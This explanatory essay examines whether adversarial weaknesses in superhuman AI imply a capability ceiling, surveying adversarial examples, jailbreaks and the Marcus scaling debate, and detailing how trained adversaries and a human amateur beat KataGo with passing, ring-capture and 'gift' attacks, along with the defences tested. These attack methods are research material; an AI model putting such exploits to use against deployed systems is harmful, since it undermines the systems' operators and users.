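# Does the adversarial vulnerability of superhuman AI systems imply a capability ceiling?

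## What does it mean to say that a weakness reveals a ceiling?

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of an AI system to fail on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers have found it in image classifiers, language models and game-playing programs, including programs that outplay every human. The best-known case comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Yet in 2022 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, repeatedly beat KataGo, a program stronger than AlphaGo, as Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) describe in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*.

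Sceptics about current AI read such defeats as a sign that the program never understood the game and that the methods behind it will stop improving. Other researchers see a strong system with a weakness, and expect it to keep getting stronger even with that weakness. The two sides disagree partly about facts, but much of the dispute comes from the word "ceiling", which people use for at least four different claims.

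### Ordinary inputs and hostile ones

Average-case performance is how well a system does on ordinary inputs, such as the photographs in a test set or users' everyday questions. Worst-case performance is how well it does on inputs that an attacker picks to make it fail, and a system is robust if it does well on those inputs.

Average-case performance corresponds to E[L(x, y)], the expected loss over ordinary inputs x with correct answers y, where the loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For the worst case, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses E[max L(x + δ, y)], where the attacker picks the most damaging change δ from a permitted set. Since an attacker may also leave the input alone, the second quantity is never smaller than the first. Bad ordinary performance therefore guarantees bad worst-case performance,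 but a large worst-case loss puts no limit on how small the ordinary loss can get. Anyone who argues from an attack to a ceiling on ordinary performance needs a further premise about why the system failed.

An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that hardly perceptible changes to a picture could make an image classifier misname it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) explained how changes too small to see can add up. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight of average size m and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel value by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the sum by εmn.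 With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the sum rises by 10.5, although no pixel has visibly changed.

In games, the counterpart is an adversarial policy, a way of playing that beats one particular opponent, the victim, by exploiting its mistakes, without being strong in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that was trained to beat KataGo and loses to most amateurs. Such a policy gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would score against that fixed player than if both sides played perfectly.

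A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request. Jailbreaks differ somewhat from the other attacks, because a model that answers a forbidden question correctly has failed to refuse as its developer intended but has made no mistake about the subject.

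Success against fixed attacks alone, meaning attacks the defender knows before building the defence, is weak evidence of robustness. An adaptive attack, which is developed against the finished defence, may still succeed. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo by luring it into passing its turn too early. They gave KataGo a hard-coded rule against such passes, which stopped that trick, and then trained a new adversary against the repaired program. The new adversary found an unrelated weakness and won all 1,048 test games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search.

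### From a blunder to a wall

The sceptical argument runs from an embarrassing failure to a forecast about a whole technology. Laid out in full, it goes like this:

1. The system fails on an input that a competent person would handle easily.
2. So it lacks the concept that the person uses.
3. So its successes come from matching patterns in its training data.
4. So more data and computing power will stop helping.

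The blogger Scott Alexander reconstructed most of this argument to dispute it in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a June 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. Each step of the argument can fail.

The comparison with a competent person is imperfect. The Go adversary needed roughly 500 million training steps against frozen copies of KataGo before it reliably beat a strongly superhuman version, and nobody can train against frozen copies of a human champion. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, raises the possibility that people also have adversarial examples, which stay hidden because experiments on humans are expensive and the brain is hard to inspect. The comparison still holds for Go, though. As Gleave and colleagues put it, a system can surpass top professionals in the common case and do worse than an amateur in certain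 situations.

Inferring from the failure that the system lacks a concept requires further argument. In the classic statement of this view, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers that excel on the test set "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared what the classifiers learn to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only on naturally occurring data. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) formalizes this worry. Several different rules can fit the same training data, and a network may learn a "false structure", a rule that gives right answers on that data but leaves the network open to attack.

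The best evidence against this link is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They took ordinary training pictures, chose a new label for each without regard to what it showed, and altered each picture very slightly until an existing classifier gave the new label. Then they trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with those labels. The whole collection looks mislabelled to a person, yet the new classifier did well on ordinary pictures with their correct labels. It could only do this if the faint patterns that the attack manipulates are real signs of what a picture shows. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples have other causes. A sceptic can also accept the result and still object that a classifier that relies on patterns people can't see hasn't learned what a dog is. The experiment shows that the high scores reflect real skill, but it doesn't settle how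 far that skill extends beyond that kind of picture.

Alexander questioned the step from a missing concept to mere pattern matching, because he doubted that pattern matching and having a model of the world are alternatives. He thought that the brain also starts by predicting patterns, and that what people call a model of the world is the deepest layers of pattern matching. He asked a five-year-old the questions that a well-known sceptic had used to test the language model GPT-3. She got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%, yet nobody concludes that a child lacks some part of the brain that adults have. One child is a small sample, and Alexander said he was close to 50-50 on the underlying theory. But he also argued, without relying on any theory of the brain, that if pattern matching turns out to be powerful enough, calling it pattern matching does not limit what it can do.

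The forecast depends on the last step of the argument, which attacks support least. An attack tests one system at one moment, while a ceiling is a claim about a trend. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and GPT-3 had about 100 billion, and GPT-3 reasoned noticeably better. Alexander asked why a later model shouldn't solve all reasoning problems if one model solved 20% of them and the next solved 40%.

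A weakness can reveal a ceiling when it comes from a gap in the training data, because making the network larger does not supply the missing cases. The psychologist Gary Marcus found an example in 1997, when he trained small networks to copy binary numbers using only even numbers. They learned to copy even numbers, including some they had not seen, but failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never met a case in which the last digit should be 1. Adding units and layers did not help. Such a ceiling would no longer apply wherever someone can supply the missing cases.

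Goodfellow and colleagues compared deep networks to Potemkin villages, but they also called the criticism of these networks "somewhat misguided", for a related reason. A deep network can represent a rule that resists attack, but ordinary training doesn't require it to learn one. They tried adversarial training, in which a system is trained on attacks so that it learns to resist them. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly. They tested mainly against the method of attack they had trained on, so the figures are weak evidence of robustness in general. Still, training reduced the vulnerability, so the vulnerability alone doesn't establish a ceiling.

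### What the sceptics predicted

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) raised ten concerns about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". One was that these systems are easy to fool. His examples included a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle, and an experiment in which adding irrelevant sentences to passages cut the average accuracy of sixteen question-answering systems from 75% to 36%. He traced these failures and several of the other concerns to one cause: networks do well close to their training data and break down further from it. He wanted researchers to supplement deep learning with other techniques, not abandon it.

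The plainest claim of a slowdown in Marcus's paper is its epigraph, a remark by François Chollet of Google that deep learning for vision and speech had "entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Marcus himself expected deep learning to work best in stable worlds with unvarying rules and gave Go as his example, so the Go programs were defeated in a domain where he had expected them to be strong.

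Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, came closer to asserting the whole chain. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), first published in the *New York Times* in November 2018, she took the poor robustness of deep learning as a sign that machines lack humanlike understanding, and judged that deeper networks and larger datasets alone were not likely to supply it. The words "alone" and "not likely" qualify that judgment. Heaven (2019), in *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, published in *Nature*, reported that nobody had a fix for the overall problem of brittle AI, but this described the situation in 2019 and was not a forecast.

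*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which Marcus published in Nautilus in March 2022, made the phrase famous. The essay makes three separable claims. The first is that the scores that improve with scale, such as accuracy in predicting the next word, do not measure comprehension. The second is that deep learning suits tasks where rough results will do, but is "just not good enough" where one error can cost a life. Marcus hedged the third, which is the one readers remembered, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and perhaps approaching diminishing returns. As evidence he cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. About the only deliberate attack he mentions is a paper label reading "iPod", which led a classifier to call an apple an iPod.

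Others took the essay to be making a broader claim. Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025) that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun all ridiculed it in public. Alexander thought Marcus believed that improvement would stop somewhere before human level and that GPT's failures proved the approach a dead end. Marcus objected to the word "proves", as Alexander recorded in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus replied that the failures were "evidence (not proof)" and that he did not doubt language models had some room to improve. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance of reaching artificial general intelligence and reliable reasoning by scaling up existing kinds of network at under 20%. He explained that the "wall" meant the abilities that fail to improve with scale.

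Marcus has held to that reading. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he said in March 2024 that he would soften the original essay's title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. In a post on X, he wrote that the essay was only about whether scaling language models would be enough without symbolic tools such as code interpreters, not about AI's upper limits. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford parodied the "wall" in May 2026, Marcus (2026) replied that hybrids of neural networks and symbolic tools were saving deep learning from hitting it.

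The texts mostly support Marcus, who predicted a limit to one method, scaling on its own, rather than a halt to AI. But the essay's title and its sentence about scaling limits gave his critics some basis for their reading. Marcus has since said that the essay was right about "the slowing of pure LLMs" (large language models), among other things, but conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, might work. His narrow prediction has also become hard to test because developers now ship language models with code interpreters and other tools, so people can credit a success to either scaling or the hybrid system. Marcus proposed the clearest available test in 2022, when he said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about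 the characters.

### Fragile and capable at once

The researchers who found the weakness in Go programs described robustness as lagging behind capability, and did not conclude that progress would stop. Gleave and colleagues wrote, "Just because a system is capable does not mean it is robust", in response to optimists who expected vulnerability to disappear as systems improved. Wang and colleagues asked whether gains in average-case performance lead to worst-case robustness, and concluded that capability is not enough and that robustness needs a dedicated effort.

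*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, 45% that they solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never do. "Solved" here means only that attackers cannot in practice exploit systems to cause catastrophe. These are subjective guesses from March 2023, but they put 80% of the probability on futures in which AI transforms the world, or could, while still open to serious attack. The essay also discusses the sceptical reading, in which current systems may offer only a "facsimile of intelligence", so that transformative AI is decades away and robustness will come with real understanding. It describes this view as plausible at first sight and expresses deep uncertainty.

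Capability and robustness are separate but related. According to the essay, pre-training, the broad first stage of training on large datasets, makes image classifiers harder to attack, so capability and robustness sometimes improve together. The essay also cites evidence of a trade-off, since the most robust classifiers score worse on ordinary pictures than fragile ones. If this "robustness tax" is general, the most capable system at any given time will tend to be fragile, and making it robust will reduce its ordinary skill. Fragility would then slow down only those who insist on removing it.

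### Four claims and how to test them

The progress ceiling claim is that a system's ordinary performance will stop rising because of the flaw that attacks reveal. A plateau in scores that occurs because developers run out of data or money doesn't support this claim.

The reliability ceiling is the claim that worst-case performance will stay poor however good ordinary performance becomes. A long run of broken defences suggests such a ceiling but doesn't prove it, since the next defence might hold. Theory can provide stronger support. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that vulnerability is the general rule for a type of network common in image recognition. For Go, the practical question in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* is whether the program has one or two bugs that extra training could fix, or whether a new adversary will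 always find a new exploit.

A system has shallow competence when it scores well without the concept the task seems to require, so its scores overstate its skill. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes one such program, which classified small patches of a picture separately and added up the results. It ignored how the patches fitted together, yet still recognised objects with surprising accuracy. One successful attack rarely shows whether a particular system's competence is shallow in this way.

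The use ceiling is the claim that fragility limits which tasks a system can be trusted with, however skilled it is. Gleave and colleagues concluded from Go that it is unwise for now to deploy AI in any security-critical setting. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, quoted by the University of Edinburgh, has likewise warned that models will not be used as widely as people would like if making them misbehave is trivial. The limit also depends on safeguards outside the model, since a bank that caps the size of every transfer can tolerate a program that a fraudster sometimes fools.

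Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. A shallow system could keep improving for decades if developers keep widening the data. A reliability ceiling leads to a use ceiling only where monitoring, spending limits and human checks cannot make up for a fragile model. A report that an attack worked is not enough to distinguish the four claims. That requires evidence of how ordinary scores and the difficulty of a successful attack changed from one generation of systems to the next.

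| Claim | What we should observe if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress ceiling | Ordinary scores level off in systems that have the flaw, and rise again once someone removes it. | Ordinary scores keep rising from generation to generation while the same kind of attack keeps working. |
| Reliability ceiling | Adaptive attacks beat each new generation and each new defence, and they do not get much more expensive. | A strong system holds out against well-funded adaptive attackers, or the cost of a successful attack climbs steadily. |
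| Shallow competence | Failures gather around a particular concept, and turn up without any attacker when inputs drift away from the training data. | The system solves unfamiliar problems that call for the concept, or training on a few cases repairs the whole family. |
| Use ceiling | Organisations keep skilled systems out of hostile settings, or take losses there that cancel the benefit. | Organisations run attackable systems in hostile settings for years at a tolerable loss. |

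## How did amateur players beat superhuman Go programs?

Go offers unusually clean evidence for telling these claims apart, because ratings measure ordinary strength closely and an attacker can only make legal moves. Researchers trained a program that found a kind of position KataGo misjudges, and amateurs beat KataGo after learning from the program's games how to create such positions.

### The rules that matter

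In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board.

An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because an opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and a stone played into one eye while the other is open has no liberties. A group with no room for two eyes is usually dead, meaning that the opponent could capture it at any time. Strong players rarely bother to capture dead stones. But dead stones can come back to life if their owner surrounds the stones that surround them. If neither the surrounded group nor the surrounding group has two eyes, whoever fills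 the other's liberties first captures it.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Each then gets a point for every crossing they occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second.

### How KataGo chooses a move

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), by KataGo's developer, describes a design close to that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. A neural network takes in the board and produces several outputs, called heads. The policy head estimates how likely each legal move is to be good, and the value head estimates who will win.

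KataGo can play straight from the policy head, without search. Normally it first looks ahead by growing a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step of this search, called a visit, starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The value head evaluates the new position, and the result feeds into the averages for all the moves that led there. At each branch, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

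V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions reached through c so far, P(c) is the policy head's probability for c, N(c) is the number of visits to c, and N is the total number of visits to all moves at that branch. If N is 100, a move with 80 visits, an average evaluation of 0.60 and a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.67. A move with 4 visits, an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.1 scores 0.72, so it gets the next visit. Most visits go to moves with high average evaluations, but the formula also directs some to moves that the search has hardly tried. The program then usually plays the move with the most visits.

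Search can correct the network's mistakes, but it also depends on the network. The policy head guides which moves the search explores, and the value head evaluates positions where the search stops before the end of the game.

KataGo learned through self-play, starting from random moves. Training adjusted the policy head to match the moves that the search preferred, and the value head to predict the winner. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. Wu's main run took 19 days and about 4.2 million games, using at most 28 graphics processors. Wu also had the network predict the final score and who would own each point on the board, so that a lost game provided feedback about which area it had misjudged.

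By 2022, a crowdsourced training run had brought the total to about 57 million games. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest well-tested network of the time was as good as a weak professional when it played without search, and better than any human when it used more than about 128 visits per move. They put its rating at 512 visits at about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the world's top player. At those ratings, the network should win about 98% of games between them.

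Wang and colleagues derived these estimates by chaining together results between programs, not from matches between KataGo and top professionals. The chain starts from ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The method assumes that strength is transitive, so that a program that outranks ELF OpenGo would also beat the people ELF OpenGo beat. This is reasonable for programs playing ordinary Go, but it fails badly for the adversary.

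### Training a program against one opponent

The adversary used KataGo's general design with a much smaller network, and it started from random weights, with no knowledge of Go. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. The adversary trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Wang and colleagues let it submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, as anyone can with a downloaded program, but did not let it use the network's weights.

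The search also had to change. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies from its own policy head because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary would have predicted KataGo badly that way, so its search used the usual kind of formula on its own turns but sampled replies from KataGo's policy head on KataGo's turns. This let the adversary plan around the moves KataGo tends to make, including bad ones that no strong player would expect.

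These predictions were good for KataGo without search but only approximate with search. A more exact version of the method reruns KataGo's own search each time the adversary predicts a reply. The compute this requires grows with KataGo's visits, and it soon became impractical.

Wang and colleagues first trained their adversary against an early version of KataGo, taken from its published training history, and moved on to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Against only the strongest version, it would have lost every game and learned little about winning. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network playing without search, they gave that network more search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary could learn even from games it lost, because it had Wu's extra outputs for the score and the ownership of each point.

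### A win by passing

The first adversary trained only against KataGo playing without search, and it found a strategy that looks absurd to a Go player. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, scattered some stones in KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game.

Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won. But the match used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score the board automatically. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if all the stones bordering it are that player's. The scattered stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

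This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo won three, but its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points.

KataGo lost to the passing attack under the computer rules it had trained on most, and the researchers had switched off the optional settings that make it pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, because it works only under those rules. A better reason to discount the attack is that a little search defeats it. Even when the adversary predicted KataGo's replies more exactly, it won 88% of games against 8 visits per move but only 8% against 16, and by 32 visits the attack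 no longer worked. The attack therefore beat a network of professional strength, but not a superhuman player.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it had no legal moves left outside territory it could not lose. The patched program won all 1,000 test games against the first adversary. It also played ordinary Go about as well as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when both used 2,048 visits.

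The rule also created a weakness. In some Go standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass, but the rule forced the patched program to move. When Wang and colleagues trained one adversary from an early KataGo network instead of from random weights, it learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched program this way but lost to the original.

### The capture of a ring

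The adversary that made the result famous was trained from scratch against the patched program, and its method changed as its opponents got harder. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search, by luring it into building large groups with few liberties. KataGo could usually have saved these groups up to the last move before the capture, so a modest search was enough to avoid the trap. By about 270 million steps, the adversary was mostly attacking ring-shaped groups. Towards 500 million steps, it had learned to make the capture unavoidable several moves in advance, and it began to beat KataGo even when KataGo used search.

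A Go expert on the team annotated one typical game, in which the adversary played White and the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White's first moves were poor. Before move 10, KataGo's value head gave Black more than a 90% chance of winning, an estimate that would have been right against a normal opponent.

At move 20, White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. Any experienced player would call this group dead. Elsewhere, White played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo, which was playing Black. The expert suspected that this helped White later, because KataGo's position in the centre was so strong that it could ignore White's moves there.

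At move 74, White started using the dead stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, it closed in on Black's stones in the top left, which had formed a loop with White stones both inside and outside it.

KataGo, playing Black, had plenty of time to save the ring. Until White's move 189, a straightforward move would have saved it and won the game by a huge margin. The expert thought that someone who had played for a few months might have found that move, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189, nothing could save the ring or make up for losing it, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

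In games like this one, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the opponent captures the ring. Wu suspects that the network counts the same liberties several times as information travels around the loop, which would make a ring look much safer than it is.

In all ten of the adversary's losses that the expert examined, it had built a ring or come within one stone of building one. In four of those games, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it didn't, and KataGo saved the ring.

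Its results were still lopsided, even though it used only 600 visits per move:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The original program, which never had the rule against passing, also lost, so the patch did not cause the weakness. All these games used the strongest well-tested network from before December 2022, when KataGo's training run began to include ring positions.

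Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Most of that computing power went to running KataGo's deep searches near the end of training. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. This is a lot of computing power for a hobbyist, but far less than building a rival to KataGo would take.

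KataGo did not become less vulnerable as it got better at ordinary play. The finished attack worked well on the strongest network and on one from partway through KataGo's training, but not on a very early, much weaker network. The team's expert, explaining a similar pattern from an earlier stage of the adversary's training, said the weak network did not seem to judge the danger any better. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

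The adversary also won all 50 games against a newer and larger KataGo network with 200 visits per move. Wang and colleagues thought that the newer networks might be up to 150 rating points stronger. This is only one step up in strength and a small number of games, but it counts against a progress ceiling because KataGo kept improving at ordinary Go while the flaw remained.

### How much search helped

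A program with unlimited search would never fall into a trap, and the adversary did win less often as KataGo's visits rose. But KataGo was probably still losing most of its games at 10 million visits per move. The adversary's true win rate at that level, estimated from fifty games, could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Making that many visits takes KataGo more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

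More search could lower the adversary's win rate without improving KataGo's evaluation of rings, because the adversary predicts KataGo's replies less accurately as KataGo searches more, and KataGo might also build fewer rings. To test whether the evaluation improved, the team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move against an earlier version of the adversary. The expert found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, and reran the search there with 500,000 visits. KataGo selected a winning move in eight of the ten positions. More search therefore improved its evaluation of these positions, in addition to any effect it had on how often they arose.

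The adversary adapted to deeper search by setting longer traps. The expert compared 25 wins by the earlier version, against KataGo with 1,600 visits, with 25 wins by the final version, against KataGo with 10 million visits. The average number of moves between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. Two extra moves make a trap much harder for search to detect, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move and the value head can keep predicting a win until the capture is very close.

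Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move and gave it 1 billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. The researchers concluded that search makes a program more robust, but that more search alone was unlikely to fix this weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware. The adversary's results did not improve beyond 600 visits, which suggests that its advantage came from having learned where KataGo goes wrong rather than from calculating further ahead.

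### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary on two other superhuman programs, without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was handicapped because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Separately, at about the same time, a DeepMind team trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero. It won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy searched with 800 visits. Gleave and colleagues took both results as strong evidence that AlphaZero's general approach is vulnerable, not just one program.

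Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, then learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. News reports call Pelrine an amateur, and Wang and colleagues say a Go expert. Both are accurate, since Pelrine ranks one level below the top amateur grade, according to the Financial Times.

FAR AI's *Human games* lists Pelrine's results. On the online server KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program available on KGS at the time. In the one loss, Pelrine still captured the ring, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The adversary had beaten Leela Zero only occasionally, so a person who understood the strategy seems to have applied it to a new opponent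 better than the program that discovered it.

Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine handicap stones, free moves at the start of the game. A top professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat any human or machine.

A more recent match shows how large that handicap is. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But Shin received a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). In ordinary play the best human needs help to compete with KataGo, but a strong amateur who knew the ring attack could give a version of it nine stones and win.

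The flaw was hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse their games, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. They did not know about it either until their adversary found it, which took about a million games. The simple tricks they tested were much weaker. Playing random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of games as White against the original KataGo without search, but none of the tricks worked well once KataGo had even 4 visits per move.

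Pelrine studied the adversary's games beforehand but had no computer help during play, so PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* was wrong to joke that people can win by closely obeying a machine's orders. The attack takes some skill, but a player doesn't need to be a champion to use it. Pelrine called it "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, according to Mezha.Media. Other players have since used ring attacks against several top programs, including FineArt and Sai.

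The ring adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and beat the earlier passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. Over more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, the ring adversary settled at about novice level. Its search predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's, which may have lost it some games, but Wang and colleagues doubted that better predictions would have helped much.

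## Have Go programs been made robust since?

A fix seemed feasible, because nobody had designed KataGo to resist attack before 2022 and a novice who knows about the ring attack can easily stop it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program on ring positions in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested Wu's defence and two of the team's own. The team, which included several of the people behind the original attack, found a new attack that beat each defence.

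They had chosen Go partly because it should be an easy case for robustness. An attacker can only make legal moves, and there is no inherent conflict between playing well and resisting exploitation, since the aim of both is to win.

### What would count as robust

Researchers who test image classifiers often limit how much an attacker may change each picture, then count the errors. Go has no equivalent limit, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three definitions of robustness.

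Human robustness means that the program does not lose games that a person could have saved. In the definition, an imagined observer who knows everything about the game may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if the person could never consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, such as a win instead of a loss. The observer picks the moment, because people can't foresee where a strong program will blunder, but gives the person no hints about the right move. Requiring intent excludes beginners who save a group by accident. The definition doesn't depend on whether someone could find a similar trick against a human champion, so it avoids that problem with comparing programs and people.

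A program's training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an adversary that beats it in a chosen share of games while using no more computing power per move than the program does. Experiments can only give an upper bound, since an attack that needs less training may exist. For an adversary that wins half its games, the amount can't exceed the computing power used to train the program, because an attacker could repeat that training and get an equal opponent.

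Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compared this with how quickly the program's results improve against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. If its results improve much more slowly against the adversary, extra search is not correcting the mistakes the adversary exploits.

### Training on ring positions

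Wu was already starting some of KataGo's self-play games from unusual positions, to improve its play in situations that otherwise rarely come up. From December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games began from handwritten positions based on the ring adversary's strategy. Online players kept finding other kinds of ring, and Wu added these too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo played both sides of these games, so it practised the positions without facing the adversary.

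The original adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but eventually it stopped winning altogether. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, about half its win rate against the unprotected program.

Tseng and colleagues then tested a network from December 2023, which had received more than three times as much of this training. They retrained the ring adversary again, and it won 65% of games against this network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The new adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspected that the training had blocked many versions of the attack and left a narrower set that still worked. FAR.AI concluded in *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language summary of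 the work, that attacks had become harder to carry out but that the defences were incomplete.

A different adversary beat the same network without using rings. It set up a spot where KataGo needlessly added a second stone to one it already had there, and then captured both. KataGo would normally have taken one stone back, but the adversary had arranged the board so that this would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary could then bring one of its dead groups back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimated that the network was already superhuman at 64 visits.

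KataGo's mistake is odd, because its network's input marks every move that the repetition rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. Wu later found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the ring training probably didn't cause the weakness. However, the attack fails against deeper search, and its win rate drops steeply above 1,024 visits.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring. This adversary won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped training it because of the expense, while its results were still improving.

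The rise from 27% to 56% at 65,536 visits does not mean that KataGo had become easier to exploit. The larger ring also worked better than the previous attack against the December network, winning 35% of games at the same number of visits. Tseng and colleagues guessed that the earlier adversary had got stuck on a version of the attack that was hard to improve.

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand in 2022, also tried the new attacks without computer help during play. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo had a single visit per move. The ring attack designed for the December network took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, but with the larger ring he beat that network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

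### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method relies on someone finding each trick and adding it to the training. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate this. Starting with the 2022 network and the original ring adversary, they trained KataGo against the adversary until its results stopped improving. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat the new version. They ran nine rounds of this. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so it saw far more attacks than in Wu's training.

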